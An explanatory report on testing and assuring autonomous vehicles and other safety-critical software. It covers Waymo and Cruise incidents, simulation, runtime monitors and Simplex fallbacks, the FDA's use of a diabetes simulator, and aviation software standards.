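Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. A human driver may well understand a set of cones that the previous driver misread, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until someone changes the software, the cones or the route.

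Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked those zones higher relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of a series of incidents in active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and did not yet have a remedy. Some of the incidents behind the ban may date from before June, but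 a second recall for much the same behaviour means the summer's software fix did not cover every case.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, about junctions where a person directs traffic. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. An officer's signal overrides the traffic lights, but a driver also has to judge how long it applies once the officer is out of sight. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

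### Misperception or the wrong rule?

A car can break a rule because it has not perceived the fact that makes the rule apply, or because it has perceived the fact and followed a different rule. Engineers need to know which, since a better detector won't correct a bad ranking. The public record settles this for some of the incidents:

| Incidents | Did the car have the relevant fact? | Did it follow the right rule for what it had? |
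|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Yes, but it also had a false prediction that it was in the way | No |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | No, a remote agent gave a wrong answer | Yes |
| Most school-bus incidents after the fix | Not known | Not known |
| San Francisco blackout | Yes, by Waymo's account | It waited for confirmation when it could have gone |
| Flood, 20 April 2026 | Partly, since the depth was uncertain | No |
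| Phoenix ramps | No, it did not recognise the signs | Not tested |
| Bay Area freeway lanes | Not clear | Not clear |

Even the clearest case involves both kinds of error. In the autumn incidents, the cars recognised the buses, so a better bus detector would not have fixed the problem. But the software also had to predict what the bus or another vehicle was about to do, and its prediction was wrong. Prediction comes between perceiving a scene and choosing a rule, so an error in it can lead the software to choose the wrong rule.

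In the flood, the car's software had not determined how deep the water was, and perhaps no sensor on board could have measured it. A careful driver who doesn't know the depth stops, so the mistake was in how the software responded to not knowing. In the Bay Area case, Waymo's "and/or" leaves open whether the failure was in recognition, priority or both. Its June update changed both, so even a complete success would not have shown outsiders which had caused the failure.

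On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Head Topics gives the car's speed as about 17 mph where the limit was 25, so the car apparently obeyed the speed limit. NHTSA is investigating whether it was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, when a car may obey the limit and still be going too fast.

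### What could simulation have shown before release?

Simulation could probably have caught the autumn school-bus defect. Simulating ordinary traffic would have been slow, because there was only one citation per 1.2 million miles, but engineers can put a stopped bus in every run. If the car moved off early at one bus in 200, 600 runs would have had a 95 percent chance of showing the defect at least once. Each run would have had to continue until the bus's lights went off, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. Boeing's joint simulations of Starliner similarly ended before the clock error had any effect.

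The trigger is harder to simulate. The cars moved because of what the software predicted about other road users, and a simulated bus that behaves too neatly might never have produced the false prediction. Replaying recorded drives would have avoided this difficulty. Replay is usually a weak test of driving decisions, but it suits a waiting car because the recording matches what the software would have sensed as long as the recorded car and the simulated car both stay still. Engineers could have run the August release on school-bus stops recorded with earlier releases and checked whether it ever commanded the car to move too soon. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, so it had presumably recorded many such stops.

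Waymo does not say in its recall report whether it ran a test like this before the August release. It describes its testing of the fix only as "successful validation", with no scenarios, number of runs or pass criteria. For the construction-zone software, the July report lists the changes but no tests. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA demanded every test and simulation related to the school-bus incidents, with the criteria and results. It also asked for Waymo's rules on when the software or a remote agent may decide to pass a stopped bus.

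If Waymo replayed the known incidents with the new software and every car stayed where it was, that would be good evidence that the company had removed the fault it identified. It would not show whether the fix prevents incidents with other causes, such as a wrong answer from an agent.

Engineers would have to include the agent in the simulation to find that failure. A simulator in which the agent always answers correctly cannot reproduce what happened on 12 January, and relying on one would resemble Boeing's assumption that pilots would reliably recognise an MCAS fault. Waymo could show agents recorded scenes with known answers and measure how often they are wrong under the time pressure of a real shift. It could also deliberately feed wrong answers into the simulator and see whether the car moves. According to the NTSB, a single "No" from one person was enough to send a stationary car past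 a school bus with its arms out. Designers who had seen this in a simulator might have required a second opinion, or made the car wait until its own cameras also showed the arms folded in.

The flood and construction-zone incidents call for simpler tests. Flooded roads and lane closures are familiar hazards, so a tester could have included them without hindsight. In April the real sensors detected the water, so a crude simulated flood, with "the car stops" as the pass criterion, could have exposed the decision to keep driving. The Bay Area events would have required a test that combined a closed lane with another hazard that made the closed lane look safer, because tests that present one hazard at a time would miss the problem.

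The delays during the blackout arose because the cars shared a limited number of human agents who answered their requests. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this problem, however many dark junctions the car crossed, because it could have stopped, sent a request, received a prompt answer and driven on. The simulation would have needed to include the whole fleet, the agents, and a power cut that affected a large part of the city at once.

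## Can software detect that it has left the conditions it was tested for?

Engineers who cannot test every situation can add a run-time monitor, which checks whether the software is still operating in conditions that the tests covered. If it isn't, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers trust more, such as stopping at the roadside. Monitors work well for departures from tested conditions that somebody has defined in advance and that a sensor can measure. For other departures, monitors in published tests have missed many dangers, raised many false alarms, or both.

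*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares operating conditions with written limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs unlike the training data. A model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in a neural network's internal values or output.

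### Comparing conditions with written limits

Suppose a driverless shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) covers roads with a speed limit of up to 50 km/h, in daylight, with at least 150 metres of visibility. Its ODD monitor would repeat these steps:

1. Read the speed limit from the map, the light level from a sensor and the visibility from the cameras.
2. Compare each reading with its limit.
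3. Start the fallback if any reading stays outside its limit for more than two seconds.

Engineers can completely verify rules this simple. If the readings are correct, the monitor will detect every departure from the written limits that lasts longer than two seconds. It won't detect a condition that nobody listed, such as a flood, nor will it detect a mistake the software makes in good weather on a permitted road.

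A monitor that checks whether software is within its operational design domain (ODD) may lack the readings it needs. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for software that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. It required clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a position within a standard approach path. Their data recorded the aircraft's position and angles but not the weather, so the monitor could check only the approach path. It could not detect the artificial fog that the researchers added to the images.

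A camera and a model trained on both images and text might fill such gaps. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, mostly Volkswagen researchers, showed four such models pictures of 232 road conditions, including worn markings and types of rain. The best model named the right condition in 73 percent of the pictures. The researchers judged this too low for use on board, because the system might start driving in conditions it can't handle. They also warned that a false detection can trigger a needless fallback, which is a hazard in dense traffic. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

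### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector compares new inputs with the training data, so it needs no list of conditions. In the runway study, the detector measured four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It flagged any new image in which at least one property fell outside its usual range in the training images. More complex detectors compare the patterns inside a neural network instead.

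The difficulty is that developers train the detector without examples of what it has to detect. Its error rate in use is

(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs flagged) + α × (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted)

where α is the proportion of inputs that come from new conditions. Suppose 1 percent of the training images show fog, and α is 10 percent. If half of the images from new conditions look exactly like the foggy training images, accepting fog adds 5 percentage points to the error rate, while flagging it adds only 0.9. The detector should therefore flag fog. If none of the new images look like that, it should accept fog. The training images are the same in both cases, so more of them would not show which rule is better.

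*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a detector can learn to approach the lowest possible error rate, whatever the new conditions are. It proves that no method can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as in the fog example. Some of its impossibility results hold even without overlap. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. It also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when the new images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

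Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, but they too found that detection can't always be learned, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the images don't show whether a gap contains ordinary scenes that nobody has photographed yet or scenes of an unfamiliar kind. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a minimum distance, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. Its error rate will approach zero as examples are added. But developers would have to know the distance in advance, which means making an assumption about conditions they haven't seen.

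A detector can still be useful even though these theorems rule out a universal guarantee. A car trained in California could probably detect snow. But it is hard to see how any detector of unfamiliar images could distinguish a van queueing at temporary traffic lights from one that has broken down, because both look like the vans in the training data.

### Do monitors catch the errors?

The runway software made an error on about 20 percent of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues measured how many of these errors each monitor caught and how many correct results it rejected. Their figures imply the following shares:

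| Monitor | Errors caught | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 21% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| Model-scope | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal numbers in both columns. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than random rejection, while the model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The comparison slightly understates the ODD monitor's performance, because that monitor is meant to reject every image outside the limits, including those the software gets right. Together, the three monitors rejected 31 percent of all images needlessly. The researchers deliberately used simple monitors, but concluded that needless rejections remain too common for safety-critical use.

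The OOD monitor's results varied widely on artificially degraded images. In medium fog, it caught about three-quarters of the errors but rejected 79 percent of all images. With medium "frosted" blur, it caught only about 16 percent of errors.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) also suggests that unfamiliar images are a poor guide to errors in driving software. The researchers tested monitors on 5,119 recorded moments. They counted a failure if the software's planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. Each monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. A monitor that measured how unusual each camera image looked had a score of 0.500, no better than chance. One that used the car's motion, its route command and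 the planned path scored 0.900.

This second monitor had learned from examples of failure, so developers would still have to collect the right failures. Many of its examples were harmless differences in speed or timing from the human driver. When Advani and colleagues had the same kind of monitor predict whether the planned path would pass within a metre of another road user, it scored only 0.703.

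### Language models as monitors

A language model trained on images might recognise dangers that a narrower detector would miss, because it has learned from much more than driving. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed two such models scenes from the CARLA simulator with the car's planned path drawn on them, and asked whether the path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. Without adjustment, one model flagged 4.6 percent of the dangerous paths and the other 39.1 percent.

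The researchers then used conformal prediction, a method for choosing an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee. In its simplest form, engineers collect, say, 99 paths known to be dangerous, and the monitor scores how safe each one looks. They set the threshold at the 90th lowest score, and the monitor raises an alarm for any new path that scores at or below it. It should then miss at most 10 percent of dangerous paths. Marques and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the models' internal values and gave more weight to similar scenes.

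With these changes, the two monitors flagged 89.6 and 88.4 percent of the dangerous paths, but also 51.8 and 44.5 percent of the safe ones. Only about a quarter of the alarms were correct in this test, where one path in six was dangerous. Dangerous paths are much rarer in real driving, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct.

The guarantee also assumes that new scenes come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. A car that has left its tested conditions breaks this assumption. The 10 percent limit therefore applies to familiar driving and may not hold when the monitor is most needed. The monitors came close to their target in scenarios not used for calibration, but these were of the same three types, such as pedestrians on the road.

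### What false alarms cost

Even a far more accurate monitor would cause many needless fallbacks in a large fleet. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and check their conditions once a minute, for a total of 1.8 million checks a day. If 0.1 percent of those checks give a false alarm, there will be 1,800 needless fallbacks a day, or about one per car every 17 hours of driving.

Suppose cars in the fleet also leave their tested conditions 20 times a day, and the monitor catches 18 of these. Then about 1 percent of the fallbacks are necessary. The monitor makes the fleet safer only if a necessary fallback prevents, on average, more than 100 times as much harm as a needless one causes. That may be true if the car can pull into an empty parking bay, but it is less likely if the car stops in a motorway lane.

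Engineers could require two alarms in a row. If the false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about two a day. But a dirty lens or an unusual shadow may cause several false alarms in a row. Waiting a minute for the second alarm also means driving another 830 metres at 50 km/h. More frequent checks would shorten the wait but create more opportunities for error.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

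Engineers can also monitor whether the system is about to become unsafe, whatever the cause. They call this run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version that works as follows:

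1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A decision module calculates where the system would be if it followed that command for one short interval.
3. The module checks whether the simple controller could keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, the module passes on the command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe are the recoverable states, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines them. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, suppose the simple controller just brakes fully. With speed v, braking deceleration a and t seconds between checks, it must take over before the distance to the obstacle falls below about

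v²/(2a) + v × t

If the car needs 14 metres to stop from 60 km/h on a dry road, and there are ten checks a second, the controller has to take over about 16 metres from the obstacle. The engineers can then prove that the car won't hit the obstacle, however badly the neural network behaves, without knowing why the network would have driven on.

The proof assumes that the distance reading and the value of a are correct. On packed snow, a car that started braking at 16 metres would hit the obstacle at about 49 km/h. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* adds that the simple controller and the decision module must themselves run correctly in every cycle, because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The decision module's choice must also be final. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which a safety rule required braking when animals crossed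 the road, but the planning software gave its normal path a higher score and the car hit them.

Aircraft makers have used similar designs for decades. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that the Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The F-16's ground-avoidance software also has this structure, but it overrides the pilot instead of a complex software controller.

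ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, sets out run-time assurance for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. It first appeared in 2017 for drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. The design surrounds the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, which engineers must show are dependable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that such designs may allow the use of a controller that engineers can't certify on its own, if they thoroughly verify the monitor, the decision logic and the backup.

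Verifying the backup can be difficult too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check during operation that the backup's next commands are safe, instead of proving the backup safe in advance. They proved that this design would prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft will move.

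### When the fallback is the wrong move

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over, as Fortune (2024) reports. She survived with severe injuries.

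Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car then classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

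Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a scrape along the side because it clears the lane. With a person under the car, the only safe fallback was to stay still. Pulling over therefore relied on its own domain assumption, that nobody was in the way, and the software had to judge whether this was true. This is an example of the regress argument, since a fallback for bad judgement also requires judgement. The most serious software failure in the case occurred during the response meant to make the car safe after a collision, rather than during ordinary driving.

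Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA's summary, the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Always staying still would not be safe either, because a car might stop on a level crossing. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of a fallback and how the car stops affect safety after a fault.

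The commissioned reports have limits as evidence. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report barely discusses GM's role. Koopman (2024), who analysed both reports, notes that Exponent's report was published with redactions. But the recall supports Exponent's central finding, and Cruise had little reason to invent a defect in its own software.

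### Handing the decision to a person

A person on board may correctly interpret a situation that the software doesn't, but needs time to do so. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control on a motorway when the car prompted them to. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6 seconds when they were reading. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 180 metres in 6 seconds and almost 800 in 26. The prompts were not urgent, so drivers might react faster in an emergency, though with less time to work out what is wrong.

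Air France flight 447 shows how a handover can fail even when the monitor works. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic. The flight computers detected that the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Other crews had coped with similar sensor failures, so the handover did not make the crash inevitable, but it gave the pilots control when their instruments were unreliable and they had little time to understand why.

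Remote staff also have to work with a delay. If video and commands together take a quarter of a second to travel, a car at 50 km/h covers 3.5 metres in that time. Remote help is therefore better suited to questions that can wait until the car has stopped safely. Remote staff can still be wrong, as when a Waymo car drove past a school bus because of an agent's incorrect answer.

False alarms could cause fewer problems if people reviewed them. If an agent spent one minute on each of the fleet's 1,800 daily false alarms, the work would take 30 hours a day, or about four shifts. But with 100 false alarms for every real one, agents might start to dismiss alarms out of habit. Developers would have to test the agents along with the software to measure how often that happens.

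### Less testing, or different testing?

A monitor saves no testing time if engineers wait for the system to leave its tested conditions in normal operation. Suppose the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the system leaves its tested conditions in a dangerous way once in 10,000 hours. The monitor and fallback must then fail in no more than one of every 100,000 such cases. By the rule of three, engineers need 300,000 cases without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence. At one case per 10,000 hours, that takes three billion hours, as long as testing the system without a monitor.

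Engineers save time only if they can create the dangerous cases themselves, which they often can for Simplex. A car that is too close to an obstacle is in much the same physical situation whether its neural network misread a shadow or ignored a pedestrian, so engineers can test the braking controller from many speeds and distances without listing the causes. They still have to test the sensors and measure the grip of real roads, but this is much less work than testing everything the neural network might do. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated crashes and applied full braking when a new monitor raised its alarm. This prevented 82 of the crashes, but the study had not yet compared it with braking at times when there was no alarm.

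Relying on a monitor to recognise unfamiliar conditions shifts most of the testing burden to the monitor. Engineers need examples of those conditions to test it, but they would have used the same examples to test the driving software. *EvoEye* (2026) proposes a collision monitor that guides the collection of new test scenarios to correct its own weaknesses. This may find the weaknesses sooner, but the monitor then needs its own testing programme, and engineers still have to work out which conditions the scenarios leave out.

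## When do aviation and medical regulators accept simulated evidence?

Medical and aviation regulators accept simulation in place of some physical tests, but usually to support a narrow conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let researchers replace animal tests of insulin-dosing software with simulation, but still required them to test it on people. Aviation authorities let manufacturers calculate the strength of some structures instead of testing them, if the method has proved reliable on similar structures.

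### A simulator in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over the years, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours and may be fatal. An automated pump has to set doses using a sensor under the skin, whose readings lag behind blood glucose.

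Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of patients with type 1 diabetes, to test insulin-dosing algorithms without endangering anyone. The FDA accepted it in January 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of these algorithms. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that three months later the agency allowed a human trial of one algorithm based on simulation alone.

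The algorithm under test is real, while models replace the patient, the sensor and the pump. The patient model treats the body as a set of connected compartments, such as the stomach, the gut and the blood plasma, and calculates how fast glucose and insulin move between them. For example, the rate at which the liver releases glucose is

EGP = k₁ − k₂ × G − k₃ × X

where G is the amount of glucose in the plasma and X is the delayed effect of insulin. The liver releases less glucose when either is high. The constants differ from person to person, so a virtual patient is a set of values for the model's 26 parameters. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, with 100 each of adults, adolescents and children.

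Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulator with real data. The effect of insulin varied among the virtual patients much as it does among real ones. The simulator also reproduced glucose curves from a trial with children and from adults in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose. The team checked the sensor model against data from 56 real sensors in 28 patients. About 69 percent of the real sensor errors and 67 percent of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dl (milligrams per decilitre). The normal target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dl.

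The researchers could also simulate accidents too dangerous to stage with a patient. In one run, a pump stuck at its maximum rate began to empty its 300-unit insulin reservoir, which held several times what an average adult uses in a day. In a virtual patient who was unusually sensitive to insulin, blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl, the usual limit for low blood glucose, in 37.5 minutes. The same drop took more than two hours in a patient with low sensitivity.

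Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that a good result in simulation does not guarantee a good result in a patient, and that simulation comes before clinical trials without replacing them. They also thought it premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, since the agency had accepted it only for certain kinds of preclinical experiment. Later papers often omit this distinction. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, for instance, describes the simulator as approved and as having extremely high clinical reliability.

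### What the human trials found

Over the following year, researchers tested the new system on 20 patients, according to the University of Virginia. Eleven were in Virginia, six in Padua and three in Montpellier. The researchers had designed the dosing algorithm entirely in simulation (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010, *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*).

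Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that later closed-loop trials showed low blood glucose much more often than the simulator had. This error was dangerous because it could make an algorithm look safer in simulation than it was, and because low blood glucose can kill a patient quickly.

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe two weaknesses in the 2008 version. When the team built it, they had reliable data on how the parameters vary only for adults without diabetes. They adjusted the averages to represent patients and assumed that the variation around those averages was the same. The equations also left out a known effect, which is that insulin acts more strongly when glucose is already low. The 2013 version multiplies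 insulin's effect on glucose use by

1 + r × risk

where the risk term is zero at or above the patient's normal glucose level and grows as glucose falls below it. The new version also includes glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it drops too far. These changes affect conclusions drawn from the old version. The 37.5 minutes in the stuck-pump test may be too long because of the first change, or too short because of the second.

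Visentin and colleagues compared the new version with 96 glucose curves they had recorded after meals in 24 patients. The simulator reproduced the frequency of low glucose well. The team that built the simulator also ran the comparison, and 24 patients is a small sample, but the comparison tested the property that the earlier version had got wrong. In a doctoral thesis, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, Visentin (2016) writes that nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data when the project began. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier checks, unless Visentin means that nobody had given virtual and real patients the same meals and doses and compared the results.

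The FDA accepted both versions of the UVA/Padova simulator for a single meal only. Users could simulate several meals, but Dalla Man and colleagues warned that the results would be unrealistic, because a real patient's response to insulin changes during the day. In the early versions, the same lunch and dinner produced identical glucose curves, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the model to a full day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*. The extended model still did not represent exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, although exercise can lower glucose sharply.

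Researchers now use the simulator for much more than its original purpose, including comparing long-acting insulins and testing dosing software that has learned from data. "A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm" tests such software on ten adults and ten children from an open-source version with 30 virtual patients. If an algorithm keeps ten randomly chosen virtual adults safe, its failure rate among all the adults the model could generate may still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it keeps all 100 adults in the full set safe, the upper limit on that rate is about 3 percent. Neither figure accounts for errors in the model itself.

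### Matching the evidence to the question

In 2008, the FDA had no general method for deciding when to trust a simulation. The engineering society ASME published one for medical devices in 2018, in a standard called V&V 40, and the FDA built on it in FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Credibility here means how far the evidence justifies trusting a model's predictions for a particular purpose. The guidance has nine steps, which Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA researcher, explained in a talk of the same title:

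1. State the question about the real world that the manufacturer wants to answer. "Is the device safe?" is too broad.
2. State what the model will contribute to the answer, and what other evidence there will be.
3. Assess the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on how much harm a wrong decision could do.
4. Choose the kinds of evidence that will support the model.
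5. Set a target for each kind, with higher targets where the risk is greater.
6. Explain in advance why this evidence would be sufficient.
7. Collect it.
8. Judge whether the results are good enough, including any that missed their targets.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the results of the simulation.

The fifth step makes the effort depend on the risk. For a bench test, a manufacturer might measure one sample, several samples, or enough to support a statistical conclusion. One sample may be sufficient if an error would only inconvenience a patient, but not if the error could be fatal.

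The FDA distinguishes eight kinds of evidence, including bench tests, comparisons with individual patients and comparisons with whole populations. It treats calibration separately, because a good fit to the data used to adjust a model is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new data. The UVA/Padova team had first fitted the patient model to measurements from 204 healthy people. The fit showed that the equations could describe human metabolism, but not how often people with diabetes would have low glucose.

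Applied to the UVA/Padova simulator, the first steps give very different answers for a short hospital trial and for long-term use at home:

| Step | Short trial in hospital | Months of use at home |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it reasonable to try this algorithm on a few adults? | Can patients rely on this algorithm day and night? |
| Role of the simulator | Replaces animal tests | Would replace long human trials |
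| Reliance on the simulator | High, since the FDA had no other tests of the algorithm | High |
| Result of a wrong answer | Low glucose, which staff can detect and treat | Low glucose, perhaps while the patient sleeps alone |
| Comparison needed | Glucose after one meal, including low levels | Weeks of glucose, with exercise, illness and faulty equipment |
| Did the 2008 version have it? | Partly, since it underestimated low glucose | No |

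On this reading, the FDA's decision in 2008 was reasonable even though the simulator was wrong about low glucose. Staff were present at the trials to limit the harm, and measurements from the trials exposed the error. The error would have been much more serious if the agency had accepted the simulator in place of the trials.

The framework provides nine steps for judging credibility, but Pathmanathan notes that the guidance does not specify how much credibility a submission needs. Two reviewers could follow every step and still disagree on whether 24 patients are enough.

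The guidance also excludes models that consist only of statistics or machine learning. This applies only to the simulator, so a manufacturer could still test a neural network that doses insulin in a simulator built from physiological equations. But the guidance would not cover a medical equivalent of the learned world models that carmakers now use. A separate FDA draft for drug manufacturers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI models. It follows similar steps and adds that developers may have to keep showing that a model is credible after they start using it.

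### Aircraft software and its requirements

Airliner manufacturers normally develop software under DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The standard has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Engineers derive their tests from written requirements, which state precisely what the software must do, and they record which tests correspond to each requirement.

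They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

The thrust reversers of the A320 that overran at Warsaw are a compact example, although that aircraft is older than DO-178C. They deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. Three tests meet the level A criterion:

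| Test | Left compressed | Right compressed | Specified response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Unlock reversers |
| 2 | Yes | No | Keep them locked |
| 3 | No | Yes | Keep them locked |

The third test is the Warsaw landing as the software sensed it, and the software would pass by keeping the reversers locked.

Simulated inputs are good enough for tests like these. The tests check whether the software gives the specified response to a signal, and a made-up signal works as well for that as one from a real shock absorber. DO-178C therefore allows some testing on a simulated computer, but also calls for selected tests on the actual one, because some errors appear only there. The reality gap matters much less in these tests than in a test of whether the aircraft will stop.

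Coverage also helps engineers find code that no requirement calls for, but it can't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot, because nobody will have written code for it.

DO-178C mostly takes the requirements for the whole system as given. Engineers establish those requirements in a separate process, covered by ARP4754B, a set of guidelines from the engineering standards body SAE International. In that process, they check whether the requirements are correct and complete, and decide how serious each failure would be, which determines the software's level. Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS belonged to this process, so more thorough testing of the code would not have corrected it. Software engineers must still tell the people assessing the system's safety about any requirements they add.

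### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In the late 2010s, a group of regulators, researchers and manufacturers tried to state what all these detailed objectives are meant to achieve. They arrived at three "Overarching Properties", which the NASA researcher Michael Holloway set out in 2019. Paraphrased, they are:

- **Intent:** the written description of the system's behaviour is correct and complete, compared with the behaviour people want.
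- **Correctness:** the system behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Correctness corresponds to verification. Intent covers the step from requirement to specification, which relies on domain assumptions. The braking logic at Warsaw satisfied correctness but not intent. Innocuity covers unwanted behaviour, such as needless emergency braking in a car.

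The scheme is useful because it stops a manufacturer from presenting evidence of correctness as if it also established intent. A million simulated runs that test software against its written behaviour count as evidence of correctness, however realistic they are. A simulation in which pilots try an aircraft's controls and object to what the software does could help establish intent.

The properties include no method for showing intent, and engineers cannot check a description against people's wishes as mechanically as they check code against a description. Holloway presents the properties as a possible basis for approving systems by means other than DO-178C, which remains the usual route.

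### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. Engineers can require a network to find the runway in a camera image, but they can't trace that requirement to particular lines of code, because the network's behaviour comes from its training. Structural coverage also loses most of its value because the code largely repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single image may execute nearly all of it.

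A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard for artificial intelligence in aeronautical systems, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee published a review of the problem, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), and a taxonomy in 2024. Its August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development.

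EUROCAE has set a later target, June 2027, for the standard's supporting information and for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning usually depends on simulators because errors in a real aircraft could cause a crash. As of late 2026, aviation has less guidance for it than for other kinds of machine learning, although it relies on simulation the most.

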